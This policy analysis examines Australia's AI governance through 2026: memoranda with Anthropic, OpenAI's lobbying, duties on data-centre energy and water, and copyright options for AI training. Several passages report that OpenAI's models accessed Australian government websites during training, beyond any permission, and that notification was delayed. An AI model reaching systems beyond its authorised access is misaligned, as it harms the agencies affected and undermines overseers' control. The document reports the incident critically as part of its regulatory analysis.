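In October 2025 OpenAI invited Ayres to speak at the launch of a report on how Australia could gain from AI. Industry associations had overseen the report and OpenAI had paid for it, as the company stated in its letter. On 1 December an adviser to Ayres emailed the National AI Plan, which was under embargo until 10 am the next day, to Kate Pounder, who handled policy for OpenAI in Australia. Pounder had been the first chief executive of the Tech Council of Australia, the industry's main lobby group. Three days after the plan's release, OpenAI launched its own programme for Australia at an event it had planned with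 ministers' offices.

The advance copy is poor evidence of influence, because OpenAI had no time left to change the plan, and governments often brief interested groups the day before an announcement. The June meeting matters more, because the government was still drafting its policy and officials told the minister that their early priorities appeared to match the blueprint's. That does not show that OpenAI shaped the plan, since a government that already wanted data centres and wider use of AI would have agreed with most of the blueprint anyway. But a company that can afford to commission a blueprint and fly in its chief economist gets a hearing that a privacy group may not.

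Anthropic's approach was quieter. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister, met the company in the United States in August 2025 and then met Amodei at a summit in India on 18 February 2026. Charlton also had a meeting booked with OpenAI that day. Amodei met the prime minister on the day of the signing and was due to have dinner with the head of the industry department.

Emails in a further release by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) show that officials consulted Anthropic while writing the Expectations. On 12 March, eleven days before publication, they promised to send the company a draft. The government had asked to discuss how the memorandum could recognise the Expectations, so it deserves the credit for clause 3.3. Consulting companies about rules they will have to follow is normal and often improves the rules, but Anthropic then received public credit for accepting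 terms it had already had a say in.

The department was also negotiating a confidentiality deed with Anthropic. Courts normally enforce deeds, so if both sides signed it, their duty to keep each other's secrets would be stronger than any promise in the memorandum.

### What the government gets in return

Supporters of such agreements argue that they are an easy way to get information early. The AI Safety Institute cannot order a company to hand anything over, and developers know far more about their models than any government does. The government and Anthropic were working on a draft in February and signed on 1 April, while the mandatory standards will not reach Parliament until 2027. The digital industry's peak body welcomed the agreement as a step towards building Australia's AI capability, according to AAP's *AI giant Anthropic signs safety pact with Australia*.

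Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, told AAP that making sure Anthropic's models were safe would not be enough if Google's and OpenAI's were not. He urged the government to invest real money instead of relying on a document that isn't legally binding. The companies also benefit from these agreements even if they do little under them. In the release announcing the deal, Ayres called Anthropic "a global leader in AI technology, safety and research", an endorsement that is useful to a company selling to cautious banks and hospitals.

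Events since then cast doubt on the idea that good relations bring early warnings. By mid-2026 OpenAI's executives had been meeting Australian ministers for a year. The company discovered in mid-August that its models had got into Australian government websites, and it took about four weeks to tell the first agencies. OpenAI had no federal memorandum, which arguably limits what the case shows, but one with the same terms as Anthropic's would not have required it to report the incident either.

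Officials had recognised this gap, as the agenda for a technical meeting with Anthropic included reporting protocols for a possible crisis affecting public safety. The memorandum contains nothing on the subject. A promise to tell the government promptly about serious incidents would have been more useful than several of the existing clauses, even without legal force, because ministers could at least have quoted it back to the company.

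The memorandum also did not protect Australia's access to models. Australian customers lost access to Anthropic's most capable models ten weeks after the signing, when the company obeyed the American order of June, IT Brief Australia reported. This did not breach any commitment, because Anthropic had not promised to supply anyone.

The memoranda are still worth having because they cost the government almost nothing and give the institute's staff a reason to contact the companies. But they become harmful if ministers present them as evidence that the companies are being supervised.

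### OpenAI's Australian Taskforce

OpenAI apologised for the June incident in late September 2026. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it committed to working with Australia on how developers and governments should identify, disclose and respond to such behaviour by AI. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that OpenAI would recruit local experts, none of them its employees, to a taskforce. The taskforce is to propose better rules for reporting incidents, and ways to protect government systems, by the end of 2026. OpenAI also offered Australian governments and businesses credits from a US$1 billion cyber defence fund, which would presumably lead them to use more of its products.

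The rapid review gave the taskforce official standing by recommending that the government engage with it "and similar initiatives". But OpenAI set up the taskforce to advise on one of the company's own failures, and neither OpenAI nor the government has to follow its advice. Experts from outside the company can still be frank and may well produce something useful, though they are less likely to have seen what happens inside OpenAI's training runs, where the June incident began.

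The review also suggested that the government explore secondments and technical placements with frontier AI companies. An official who spent six months with a company's safety team would learn what normal and abnormal training runs look like, which is hard to learn from documents. However, the company would decide what the official saw, and might offer them a job at the end.

According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), the parliamentary committee on AI proposed in October that the government place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. The access condition would turn vague exchanges like those in clause 2.1 of Anthropic's memorandum into a requirement, but only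 for companies that wanted to train models in Australia.

OpenAI has not publicly resisted the move towards binding duties. It sent Kwon to the committee's hearing in Sydney on 6 October, though Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, noted that Sam Altman, the chief executive, did not attend. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents. When Albanese announced the new regulator in November, he included a duty to notify the government rapidly, according to McGuirk (2026), in *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*.

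The government has therefore settled the taskforce's main question before the taskforce is due to report. The details are still open, and some need work. OpenAI's notices to the four agencies whose websites its models had accessed went out on three different dates between 10 and 24 September. The taskforce could sensibly propose a single office that companies must contact, with a deadline measured in hours.

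## Energy, water and other conditions on data centres

The government's most detailed demands on AI companies concern electricity and water, though incident reporting is a new demand. In March 2026 the electricity and water demands were requests. Most of the argument over making them law is about how much new power a data centre operator must pay for, and whether gas power counts towards that amount.

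### The Expectations of March 2026

The Australian Government published its *Expectations of data centres and AI infrastructure developers* on 23 March 2026. They apply to new or expanded sites that rent space to many customers, to the very large sites of cloud companies, and to "AI factories" (large centres for AI computing). Small local sites and businesses' on-site server rooms are exempt.

The first of the five expectations concerns the national interest. Operators should protect personal data, prepare for disruptions and deal openly with local communities. On energy, they should secure new clean generation "and/or storage" to offset their demand, pay their share of network costs and be ready to use less power at peak times. They should save water, use non-potable water where they can and report their consumption. They should train Australian workers. Finally, large providers of computing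 should station engineers in Australia, buy from local suppliers and give start-ups and researchers access to their machines on favourable terms.

Federal regulators would give priority to the proposals that best matched the Expectations, and would not prioritise energy-intensive proposals that matched them poorly. This was the only sanction, and it affected only projects that needed federal approval.

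Gilbert + Tobin nonetheless called the Expectations "effectively mandatory", because it thought projects that ignored power, water and local capability were unlikely to go ahead. HWL Ebsworth's *Australia’s new AI data centre expectations come with a green price tag* (2026) described them more cautiously, as non-binding but a direct influence on regulators' priorities. Gilbert + Tobin's claim is doubtful, because the states grant most approvals, and New South Wales approved 15 projects that same month, which developers must have designed before the Expectations existed.

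Environmental groups thought the document was too weak, and the industry thought it was too vague. On the day of its release, Greenpeace Australia Pacific called it "seriously inadequate" in *Australia must not follow dystopian US-style data centre path* (2026). The document set no numerical targets, and an operator could arguably have met its energy expectation with only a battery, which stores electricity but does not generate it.

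Data Centres Australia, the industry body, wanted more clarity and objected to the exemption for companies' own server rooms. It cited research that these rooms hold about 80% of the country's computing capacity and can be up to 67% less energy efficient than commercial data centres, IT Brief Australia reported. If rules make commercial centres more expensive, some businesses will keep their inefficient servers. That is a reasonable point about ordinary business computing, but it has little bearing on AI training, which is not done in office server rooms.

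### From request to obligation

On 8 May 2026 federal, state and territory energy ministers agreed that data centres should offset their electricity use with renewable generation and firming, and report that use publicly. Firming is supply that fills the gap when wind and sunshine fall short, such as batteries, pumped hydro or gas turbines. Queensland did not agree, according to National Account. The ministers asked the Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC), which makes the rules for the electricity and gas markets, how to put the agreement into effect.

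AEMC (2026) reasoned that data centres could help or hurt other customers. A data centre that signs a long contract for power gives a wind farm's lenders the certainty they need to fund it. But if demand grows faster than supply, wholesale prices and emissions rise and the grid becomes less reliable.

The Clean Energy Finance Corporation, a government-owned green investor, has modelled what could happen if data centres grow without extra renewables and storage. Wholesale electricity prices could rise by 26% in New South Wales and 23% in Victoria by 2035, mainly because expensive gas plants would run more often, according to PV Tech's *Greenpeace warns AI data centre rollout threatens to derail Australia’s clean energy*. Wholesale power makes up roughly a third of a household bill, so bills would rise by somewhat less than 10%.

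In his July speech, Albanese promised to legislate the ministers' agreement. The law would require the next generation of large data centres to pay for new renewable generation and firming, and to be what he called "net-generators, not net-users", according to PV Tech's *Australia to legally require large data centres to become net-generators*. White & Case's *Australian AI update* (2026) advised developers that new renewables and the full cost of grid and water were "now politically locked in".

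The grid and water cost requirements have stayed in place, but the renewable requirement was loosened within six weeks. On 28 July most energy ministers agreed to make data centres offset their demand with new renewable generation, according to AEMC's *Data centres bring clean firm energy, be flexible and pay their way* (2026). Queensland and the Northern Territory dissented. A month later, at National Cabinet, the federal government agreed to those two governments' request for what Mansour and colleagues called "a more energy-agnostic approach".

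Accounts of that concession differ. Net Zero Compare (2026) reported that the renewable requirement still stood, with limited exemptions for state-owned power companies. On Line Opinion's *Australia's backdown on data centres* (2026) carried the criticism that operators could now use coal and gas. In *Uncertainty on data centres causing alarm in renewable energy sector*, the Smart Energy Council, which represents renewable energy businesses, asked Albanese to clarify whether he had changed his policy. The council's members would sell more solar panels and batteries under a strict rule, but the differing accounts support its complaint that the policy was unclear.

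### The September consultation paper

In its paper, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet proposed three tiers, which Mills (2026), in *Data Center Rules Proposed for Sites Above 30MW*, set out:

| Size | Proposed duties |
|---|---|
| Below 30 megawatts | None |
| 30 to 100 megawatts | Baseline duties on energy and water |
| Above 100 megawatts, or a portfolio of 150 megawatts in total | Heavier duties, including on community engagement and workforce development |

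The exemption is generous, since a 30-megawatt site running at 80% of capacity uses as much electricity as about 36,000 households. The portfolio test stops a large company from avoiding the top tier by building many medium-sized sites, but an operator with five 29-megawatt sites, 145 megawatts in total, would avoid every duty.

The paper has five headings for large data centres, most of which build on the Expectations. The September column combines these headings with details from International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026).

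| Subject | Requested in March | Proposed in September |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | New clean generation and/or storage to offset demand | New renewable generation to offset total demand, with firming that may include gas; less use when the grid is under strain |
| Water | Efficient cooling, non-potable water where possible, public reporting | Innovative and efficient solutions that minimise use |
| Costs to consumers | A share of network and water costs | No net costs; operators pay for grid connections and for the water infrastructure they need |
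| Communities | Open and constructive engagement | Meaningful engagement with communities and councils |
| Skills | Apprenticeships and other structured training | A contribution to skills and training |

In September the fifth expectation, local capability, moved to a separate set of conditions for companies that train AI models in Australia, alongside safety duties and support for creators. A cloud company that does not train models in Australia might therefore no longer have to offer researchers cheap computing.

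The water duty conflicts with the energy duty. A data centre cooled by evaporating water may use one or two litres for each kilowatt-hour of electricity. For a 100-megawatt site running at 80%, that is 700 million to 1.4 billion litres a year, as much as 3,500 to 7,000 Sydney households use. Sealed cooling systems use far less water but more electricity. Gilbert + Tobin had warned in March that developers could not get the best result on location, energy and water at once. A single national limit on water would make sense in a dry inland town, but might waste power in a wet coastal city with plenty of recycled water.

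The duty to consult the community may not cover the kind of dispute that has cost investors most. In Maribyrnong, residents blocked Jemena, the electricity network company, and a duty on NextDC would not necessarily have bound Jemena.

On the day the consultation opened, Hannam (2026), in *Massive loophole*, reported doubts about the government's determination to power data centres with renewables and to limit emissions and waste. According to National Account's *Can we protect our water and electricity from the data centre boom*, a coalition of industry, unions and environmental and community groups had sent ministers its own eight guardrails, which included "100% additional renewable energy", transparency, and cuts to emissions and waste. None of the consultation paper's five headings mentions transparency, emissions or waste.

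### What a net generator has to do

The government uses "net generator" to mean a data centre operator that must put at least as much energy into the grid as it draws. *Australia tells AI data centres to put back more power* (Stanciuc, 2026) slightly overstates the promise in its headline, since an operator that put back exactly what it used would comply.

The operator can underwrite a new wind farm elsewhere instead of building on its own land. This normally means promising to buy the output for ten years or more so that the wind farm's owner can borrow the money to build it.

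Take a 100-megawatt data centre that runs at 80% of its capacity on average. It draws 80 megawatts, and over the 8,760 hours of a year it uses

80 × 8,760 = 700,800 megawatt-hours.

A wind farm does not produce its full rated power all the time. The share that it produces on average is its capacity factor, and 35% is a fair figure for a good Australian site. To produce 80 megawatts on average, the wind farm therefore needs a capacity of

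80 ÷ 0.35 = about 229 megawatts.

New Australian wind farms cost roughly A$3 million to A$3.5 million per megawatt, so the wind farm would cost A$700 million to A$800 million to build. That is a lot compared with the A$4.6 billion for the data centre and its chips, but the operator wouldn't bear most of it. The operator has to buy electricity anyway, so the rule costs it only the difference between the contract price and what it would otherwise have paid.

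Waiting for a wind farm to be built could cost more than the wind farm itself. A developer can often build a data centre in two or three years, while a wind farm may need longer than that for planning approval alone. If operators had to wait for the wind farm, many would go to another country. If they started first, other customers would face higher prices until the new supply arrived. *Letting data centres build first, catch up on renewables later* (Williamson 2026) reported in October that letting operators start first, as a regulator had suggested, could add A$40 billion to power bills. International Business Times reported that operators would become net producers "over time", which suggests that they would be allowed to start first. The government could allow this and charge operators for the higher prices in the meantime, as the people Williamson reported on also wanted.

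### Annual and hourly matching

The wind farm in this example generates as much electricity as the data centre uses over a year, but not in every hour. When it runs at 10% of its capacity, it produces about 23 megawatts. The data centre still needs 80, so the rest of the grid must supply the other 57.

If the wind farm ran at 10% of capacity for half the year and 60% for the other half, its average would still be 35%.

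| | Calm half | Windy half |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre uses | 80 MW | 80 MW |
| Wind farm produces | 23 MW | 137 MW |
| Grid supplies | 57 MW | 0 |
| Wind farm sends to others | 0 | 57 MW |

Under annual matching, the regulator compares the two totals for the year, and the operator has matched 100% of its use. Under hourly matching, the surplus from a windy hour does not count towards a calm one, and the operator has matched only about 64%. A battery would need about 1,370 megawatt-hours of storage to cover one calm day.

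Annual matching cuts emissions more than its critics usually acknowledge. While Australia still burns a lot of coal and gas, surplus wind power in windy hours lets power stations burn less of both. This benefit shrinks as the share of wind and solar grows, because more of the surplus arrives when the grid already has plenty of power. Annual matching also does little to lower electricity prices on calm winter evenings, when all users depend on the same gas turbines.

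Hourly matching pushes operators to buy batteries and a mix of wind and solar, but each operator has to cover its own calm hours separately. A commentary on Renew Economy objected on similar grounds to making data centres bring their own power. It argued that a grid with many power stations and customers in different places can cover shortages more cheaply than any one customer can, and that no shop or house has to bring its own generator. It also argued that higher prices will attract new supply anyway. In the long run they should, but wind farms take years to build, and households would pay the higher prices in the meantime.

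The government's proposal looks closer to annual matching. A yearly total would meet the duty to offset total demand, as International Business Times described that duty, and a separate firming requirement would cover hours with little wind. But PV Tech's *Queensland and the Northern Territory break ranks* treated annual accounting as an open question, and the government has made no firm public commitment to either method. If the firming requirement is loose enough to be met by a contract with an existing gas plant, the data centre in the example could comply while drawing about 250,000 megawatt-hours of gas power a year, over a third of its use.

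Operators would use certificates to prove that they had bought renewable power. A wind or solar farm gets one certificate for each megawatt-hour it generates and can sell it separately from the electricity, so a customer on an ordinary grid connection can buy certificates and say its power was clean. The Point's *Why data centre greenwashing is about to explode* (2026) described this as a new brand of carbon offset. Buying a certificate from a wind farm that opened in 2010 adds no new supply, because the farm would have run anyway. According to PV Tech, AirTrunk already matches 86% of its Australian energy use with renewables, but that percentage alone does not show how much new supply the company paid for.

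The energy ministers partly dealt with this in July by specifying new generation and a guarantee of origin scheme. Certificates under Australia's scheme record the hour of generation, so the government could start with annual matching and tighten it later without a new system. In November, however, Hannam (2026) reported in *Giant loophole* that renewable developers themselves disagreed about how certificates should count for data centres, which is unsurprising because the rule will decide whose electricity data centres buy.

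### Queensland, the Northern Territory and gas

Queensland's state-owned companies run most of its coal power stations. Its treasurer and energy minister, David Janetzki, said on 29 July that the state would not back ideas that "hand increased power to Canberra at the expense of Queenslanders", Argus Media reported. One option before ministers would have required data centre operators to invest in renewables in the same state or territory as the data centre. That would suit a state with many wind farms under way better than one that wants to sell power from its existing plants.

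The Northern Territory gave no immediate explanation for its opposition. It has promoted itself as a location for energy-intensive data centres, which would be a market for gas from its Beetaloo Basin. Renew Economy linked support for that gasfield directly to the effort to attract data centres. Asked in August whether the government would give way to the two dissenters, Ayres said he wanted an electricity system "based on solar and wind backed by gas and backed by storage".

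The Northern Territory's main grid, around Darwin, peaks at about 300 megawatts, so a 100-megawatt data centre would be a very large customer there. The AEMC's advice in *Data centre energy obligation* (2026) did not cover the power systems of the territory or Western Australia, so any federal duty there would have to come from the AI standards.

Chris Bowen, the federal energy minister, warned in August that dissenting states could not weaken the national floor, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Australia advances data centre energy policy on three fronts*. He had earlier said that the federal government could override them, but Mansour and colleagues doubted that its power to do so was clear. Parliament can regulate companies directly, and the High Court has read that power broadly, so a duty on data centre operators would probably survive a challenge. Forcing a state to change how its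 own power companies or planning departments work would be harder, and the federal government needs both to cooperate.

The Grattan Institute, a Melbourne think tank, thought the dispute mattered less than it seemed. It argued that a boom in gas-powered data centres in the north was unlikely because the north has few people and expensive electricity. The small population is a weak reason for AI training, which developers can do far from users, but the price of electricity is a strong one because electricity is a training site's largest running cost. Grattan was more worried that new wind and solar farms would not go up fast enough anywhere, in which case the federal rule would slow data centres in New South Wales and Victoria too.

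### New South Wales and the grid

New South Wales, the largest data centre market, published guidelines with six principles and proposed grid connection charges without waiting for federal law, according to Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *NSW data centre guidelines and network connection consultation paper*. Operators would have to provide storage and pay an entry bond of A$30,000 per megawatt and an upgrade fee of A$200,000 per megawatt (A$3 million and A$20 million for a 100-megawatt site).

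Those sums are small for a project worth billions, but the bond could still discourage phantom demand, because holding ten places in the queue would cost A$30 million. The fee may be too low if the site needs a large upgrade to the main grid.

A state bill of 5 August would let New South Wales depart from the national rules on network pricing and access, according to MinterEllison's *Every cloud has a silver lining and a solar farm and battery* (2026). Bowen's proposals for national changes, published the same day, would make data centres pay for the network upgrades their demand requires, according to Mallesons' *Three major data centre reforms announced on 5 August 2026* (2026). A developer in Sydney may therefore face state rules, federal AI standards and new national electricity rules on the same subject. Mansour and colleagues reported that the company running the state's transmission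 network has already made several of the proposed duties a condition of connection.

Refusing a grid connection is probably the strongest sanction available. A fine of a few million dollars would hardly trouble a company that spends billions on chips, but a data centre without a connection is worth very little. The sanction works only before the site is running, because a network company would be reluctant to cut off an operating data centre because a wind farm was late.

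The states keep their planning approvals, so investors will get the clarity and speed Albanese promised only if the states drop or align their own conditions. Victoria backs the national standards but also has its own, and New South Wales has asked its pricing regulator to review what data centres pay for water.

### When the grid is short of power

The AEMC has also drafted connection standards to stop data centres from causing blackouts. When the voltage on a grid drops briefly, data centres protect themselves by switching to their own backup power. In July 2024 a fault in Virginia caused 60 of them to do this at once, and the grid lost 1,500 megawatts of demand. This is dangerous because operators have to balance supply and demand from second to second. Under the draft, data centres would have to stay connected through such faults, with the strictest rules for the riskiest connections,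 according to PV Tech's *Australia’s AEMC proposes new standards to prevent data centre blackouts*.

In *Data centres without sufficient firm power could be switched off*, Hannam (2026) reported on 29 October that a rule change Bowen had proposed could force data centres to power down to help keep the grid stable.

Training sites can pause more easily than sites serving banks or hospitals, because a developer can save a half-trained model and resume later. But idle chips are expensive. Using the earlier estimate of A$3.3 billion for the chips in a 100-megawatt site, spread over five years, the chips cost the owner about A$75,000 an hour whether or not they are running. The electricity costs about A$8,000 an hour at A$100 per megawatt-hour. An owner would therefore rather pay several times the normal price for power than stop, and will usually find batteries or backup generators cheaper than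 stopping. Most backup generators burn diesel, and neighbours will notice if the operator runs them often.

Being switched off for 50 hours a year would cost the owner about A$3.8 million, which is tolerable for a project of this size. The companies will probably object less to the cost than to not knowing when it could happen and who would decide. As of early December 2026, Bowen's rule change, the tiers and the test for new renewable power are still proposals.

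## Copyright law and the training of AI models in Australia

Even if an American company could get the power and water it needs in Australia, copyright law could lead it to train its models elsewhere. Training a model involves copying millions of books, articles, songs and pictures. Australian law forbids most of that copying without the owners' permission, but American law may allow it.

### Why the place of training matters

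Australia's Copyright Act 1968 gives owners the exclusive right to reproduce their work, so anyone who copies all or a substantial part of it needs permission or an exception. A developer training an AI model downloads and stores works, then copies them again in pieces as its chips process them. It makes these copies even if the finished model contains no recognisable passage from the works.

Australia's main copyright exceptions, known as fair dealing, cover listed purposes such as research, study, criticism, parody and news reporting. A company could argue that training is research, but few would risk a billion-dollar project on that argument. The United States has a broader defence called fair use, in which a court weighs the purpose of the copying, its effect on the market for the work and other factors. The European Union's text and data mining exception lets developers copy works for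 automated analysis without permission unless the owner has opted out. The law firm Ashurst noted that the limits of both remain unsettled, because American courts decide fair use case by case and Europe has no standard way to opt out.

AI developers have faced costs under American law too. In Bartz v Anthropic, a judge ruled in June 2025 that training on books was fair use but keeping a library of pirated books was not. Anthropic paid US$1.5 billion to settle the piracy part of the case. Dundas Lawyers cited the case in warning Australian businesses to treat unlicensed data mining as prohibited.

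Each country's copyright law governs copying done within its borders, so American law applies if a company copies an Australian novel in Texas. When the picture agency Getty Images sued the AI developer Stability AI in London, it dropped its claim about training because the training had happened outside Britain.

Australian copyright law also protects an American novel copied in Queensland. A company training in Australia would therefore need permission for its whole dataset, including foreign works, though press reports often describe the dispute as one about Australian content. If the law were changed to allow training only on Australian works, the company would still need permission for most of the dataset.

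Running a trained model is much less of a copyright problem than training one, because it doesn't normally involve copying the training data again. However, models can sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, and in late 2025 an English and a German court disagreed about whether a model can be a copy of the works it was trained on. Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) predicted that Anthropic would use its Western Downs site to run its Claude models but not to train them unless the law changed.

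### From refusal to negotiation

In August 2025 the Productivity Commission raised the possibility of an Australian copyright exception for text and data mining. MinterEllison's *Copyright and AI* lists the commission's three options: leave the law unchanged, make licensing easier, or add a fair dealing exception that covers such mining.

The Australian Society of Authors (2025) objected that companies had already trained models without the permission of Australian copyright holders, which it called "uncontested". It valued the country's copyright industries at A$124 billion a year, while the music licensing body APRA AMCOS has cited A$67 billion for the creative sector. The two figures use different definitions, and neither measures what AI training would cost these industries.

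On 26 October 2025 Michelle Rowland, the attorney-general, ruled out the exception, because it would have let developers use Australian works "for free and without permission", according to the Australian Government release. She asked the government's Copyright and AI Reference Group, which includes rights holders, technology companies and academics, to look at licensing instead. The group considered three models:

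- Voluntary licensing: owners and developers negotiate, and an owner can refuse.
- A statutory licence: the law gives permission on the owner's behalf, and the Copyright Tribunal sets the price if the two sides cannot agree. As the law firm Pinsent Masons pointed out, this makes costs predictable but contradicts the government's commitment to owners' control.
- Extended collective licensing: a collecting society, which licenses works for many owners and shares out the fees, also licenses the works of people in the same field who never joined it.

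Some of the replies look odd a year later, because the technology lobby and the largest text licensing body both thought the market was working. The AIIA (2025), a technology industry body, favoured voluntary licensing and wrote that it was already delivering results. The Copyright Agency (2025), which collects fees for writers and publishers, knew of no market failure in licensing text and images. The collecting society Screenrights (2025) differed from others on the creators' side by supporting extended collective licensing, mainly to help smaller owners get paid.

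In May 2026, 18 media and creative organisations, including News Corp, Nine and the ABC, urged the government to "hold the line", according to Australasian Lawyer's *Media orgs push back against the relaxation of federal government's stance*. Writers and musicians then went to Parliament House. Graham Lovelace's newsletter pictured the novelist Anna Funder, the children's author Andy Griffiths and the didgeridoo player William Barton there with Tony Burke, the arts minister.

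In July, AI companies pitched a fund for creators, and Anthropic wanted to be able to train legally in Australia before it listed on the stock exchange, So (2026) reported in *AI companies’ pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse*. Anthropic tied a $21.6 billion investment to certainty about copyright, and a politician called the proposal a "dirty deal", according to Australasian Lawyer's *Anthropic ties $21.6bn Australian investment to copyright certainty* (2026). The companies' offer split the Labor government, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Australia AI copyright fight*.

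Whether Anthropic sought a copyright exemption is disputed. The law firm Hamilton Locke wrote in *No free pass for AI* that the company had not sought one, but had complained that it could not efficiently find thousands of small copyright owners and license their work. The distinction matters less than it seems, because a rule that lets a company use work whose owners it has not found is an exemption for that work, even if the company pays other owners.

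In a speech on 15 July, Albanese said companies should not train on Australian work without the artist's control. Digital Creators Coalition (2026) later quoted his next sentence back to him: "That includes the artist's control of the price and value of their work." Annabelle Herd, who runs the recording industry association ARIA, took the speech as a message to companies to "get on with licensing" (Jenke 2026). But Albanese spoke of control, not consent, and a right to opt out is arguably a form of control. It is harder to see how an artist who receives a share of a fund controls the price.

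### The proposals tabled in September

Two months later, on 15 September, the independent senator David Pocock tabled screenshots of a confidential government consultation titled "AI on Australian Terms". Information Age reported that it contained two proposals. Under one, a company could train on any unprotected Australian material once it had made financial deals with enough rights companies. The other was a version of extended collective licensing. Under both, creators who wanted to keep their work out of training would have to "digitally protect" it.

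Later accounts describe the options slightly differently. By 18 November, Australasian Lawyer's *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms* (2026) listed a central fund for creators and a minimum number of agreements. The table includes all three models.

| | Minimum number of deals | Extended collective licence | Central fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the company must pay | "Enough" rights companies | Collecting societies and other rights holders' organisations | The fund |
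| Creator covered by a deal | Paid under the deal | Paid through the society | No deal needed |
| Creator not covered by a deal | Company may use unprotected work, with no reported duty to pay for it | Company may use unprotected work; the society might owe the creator a share | Company may use the work; payment depends on how the fund divides its money |
| How to refuse | Protect the work digitally | Protect the work digitally | Probably the same |

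The government has not said how much is "enough", or whether it would count deals or the share of works they cover. Suppose ten publishers control a country's books, and the three largest own 70%. If the rule required five deals, a company could sign with five of the small publishers, covering about a fifth of the books, and then train on every unprotected book the others owned. A rule based on the share of books covered would force the company to deal with the large publishers.

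Either version weakens an owner's bargaining position. At present, an owner who refuses an offer can still sue over copying done in Australia. Under a minimum, if the company signs with enough other owners, it can use the refusing owner's work without paying. Each owner therefore has a reason to accept a low offer early, and the company can play owners off against one another.

Michaelia Cash, the shadow attorney-general, called the proposals a text and data mining exception "with an opt-out bolted on". She was right in that AI companies would no longer need permission from most copyright owners. The government could fairly answer that it had ruled out free use without permission, and that the companies would have to pay.

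### Opting out

A creator might protect work digitally by putting it behind a login or paywall, or by adding a robots.txt file to a website to ask automated collectors to stay away. A newspaper can do this fairly easily because it runs its own website, but a novelist usually can't, because other people sell her books, quote them and upload pirated copies. It is unclear whether a pirated copy on an open website would count as unprotected.

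News Media Alliance (2026) and about sixty other organisations from around the world argued in a joint letter to Albanese that registries were burdensome, robots.txt instructions were unworkable, and Europe's opt-out had failed in practice. EconoTimes' *Some Grayndler Artists Question Australia's AI Copyright Options* (2026) reported that some artists in Albanese's Sydney electorate also had concerns.

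An opt-out also comes late for work that companies already have in their datasets. The government could require companies to check every dataset against a register before each training run, but someone would have to build the register and persuade creators to use it. Online publishers would probably register their work, while some creators, such as retired poets, would not.

### The case for leverage

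Jenna Priestley, an assistant secretary in the Attorney-General's Department, gave the government's clearest argument for changing the law at the parliamentary inquiry on 18 September. She told the committee that copyright was the "key concern" of frontier AI companies, according to Information Age's *Matter of urgency* (2026). Australian rights holders had "very limited control and payment" when companies used their work, she said, and training models in Australia would give the government "more control" over compensation. The government had asked her department to look at attracting investment partly to gain "more leverage" over those conditions.

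Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. AI companies already train on Australian works overseas, and the owners get little for it.
2. Copyright law is the main thing keeping that training out of Australia.
3. If Australia changes the law, companies will train there.
4. The government can then make them pay creators, which it cannot do now.

AI companies pay some Australian copyright owners. OpenAI has agreements with News Corp and The Guardian, and Google has one with the Australian news agency AAP. Authors could also claim about US$3,000 a book from Anthropic's settlement, but only for books registered with the US Copyright Office in time. Most freelance writers and illustrators have received nothing from these agreements or the settlement.

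The evidence that copyright law deters AI companies from training models in Australia comes mainly from the companies. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, said in September that the company "isn't ready" to discuss local training until it gets past the copyright barriers. Anthropic's decision to lease a site for running its models is consistent with this. But companies that want a concession have an incentive to say that copyright is the only obstacle, and they have not shown that they tried to license the material. APRA AMCOS headlined its submission to the inquiry with the claim that no major AI platform had asked to license copyright material in Australia in four years. Taken literally, that is hard to reconcile with the AAP agreement, though a deal to supply news to a chatbot can differ from a licence to train.

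Large-scale AI training in Australia might require a change to copyright law, but developers would also need power connections and local partners with money, both of which were in short supply in late 2026.

The fourth step has a limit. If Australia charges for copyright, a developer can go back to Texas, so it will pay no more than the value of being in Australia plus what the same copying would cost elsewhere. The 100-megawatt training site described earlier would cost about A$850 million a year. If Australia were 5% cheaper than the alternative and copying elsewhere were free, the company would pay at most about A$43 million a year, or A$430 a year for each of 100,000 creators. The limit could be several times higher if a company short of power in the United States valued a site that was ready a year sooner, or zero if Australia were more expensive.

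Under a condition on training, creators would receive this money only for models trained in Australia, unless the government wrote the condition to cover everything a company did. If a company trained one model in Queensland and the next in Texas, the condition would otherwise cover only the Queensland model.

Where a company trains its models can therefore affect what creators earn. Today a company that trains in Australia without licences risks being sued, so it trains elsewhere and Australian creators usually get nothing. Under the proposals they would be paid something but lose the right to refuse. That right is worth little while nobody trains in Australia, but it could be worth a lot if a market for licences grows there. The Productivity Commission now recommends waiting three years before creating any specific AI exemption, according to the Digital Creators Coalition, which would give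 that market time to develop.

### Payment as a condition of sale

The government could instead require payment from any company that sells AI to Australians, wherever it trains its models. The Strategist's *Compensating creators while unlocking AI training in Australia* proposes a similar scheme, based on a permit. It argues that no combination of existing licences could protect a company training in Australia, because some copyright owners would remain out of reach and could still sue. The permit would solve that problem, and its price would depend on what companies value most, "access to the Australian market".

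Australia has already got foreign technology companies to pay for local content, wherever their servers are. Under the News Media Bargaining Code of 2021, Google and Meta agreed to pay Australian publishers because they wanted to keep doing business in the country. Meta's Facebook blocked news in Australia for several days before a compromise, and in 2024 Meta announced that it would not renew its deals. The European Union's AI Act also requires companies that sell general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for respecting copyright opt-outs, and its preamble extends this requirement to models trained elsewhere.

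A rule on sales would reach more companies than a rule on training, including those that never build in Australia. It would not depend on the law of the country where the copying took place, so it would address lawyer Jessica Bell's doubt about whether Australian copyright owners have effective remedies against offshore training. It would also leave the Copyright Act unchanged.

Existing law is much less useful here. Copyright owners can sue over some imports of infringing copies, but the English judge in the Getty case held that a model that stores no copies of the pictures is not an infringing copy. Australia would probably need a new statute.

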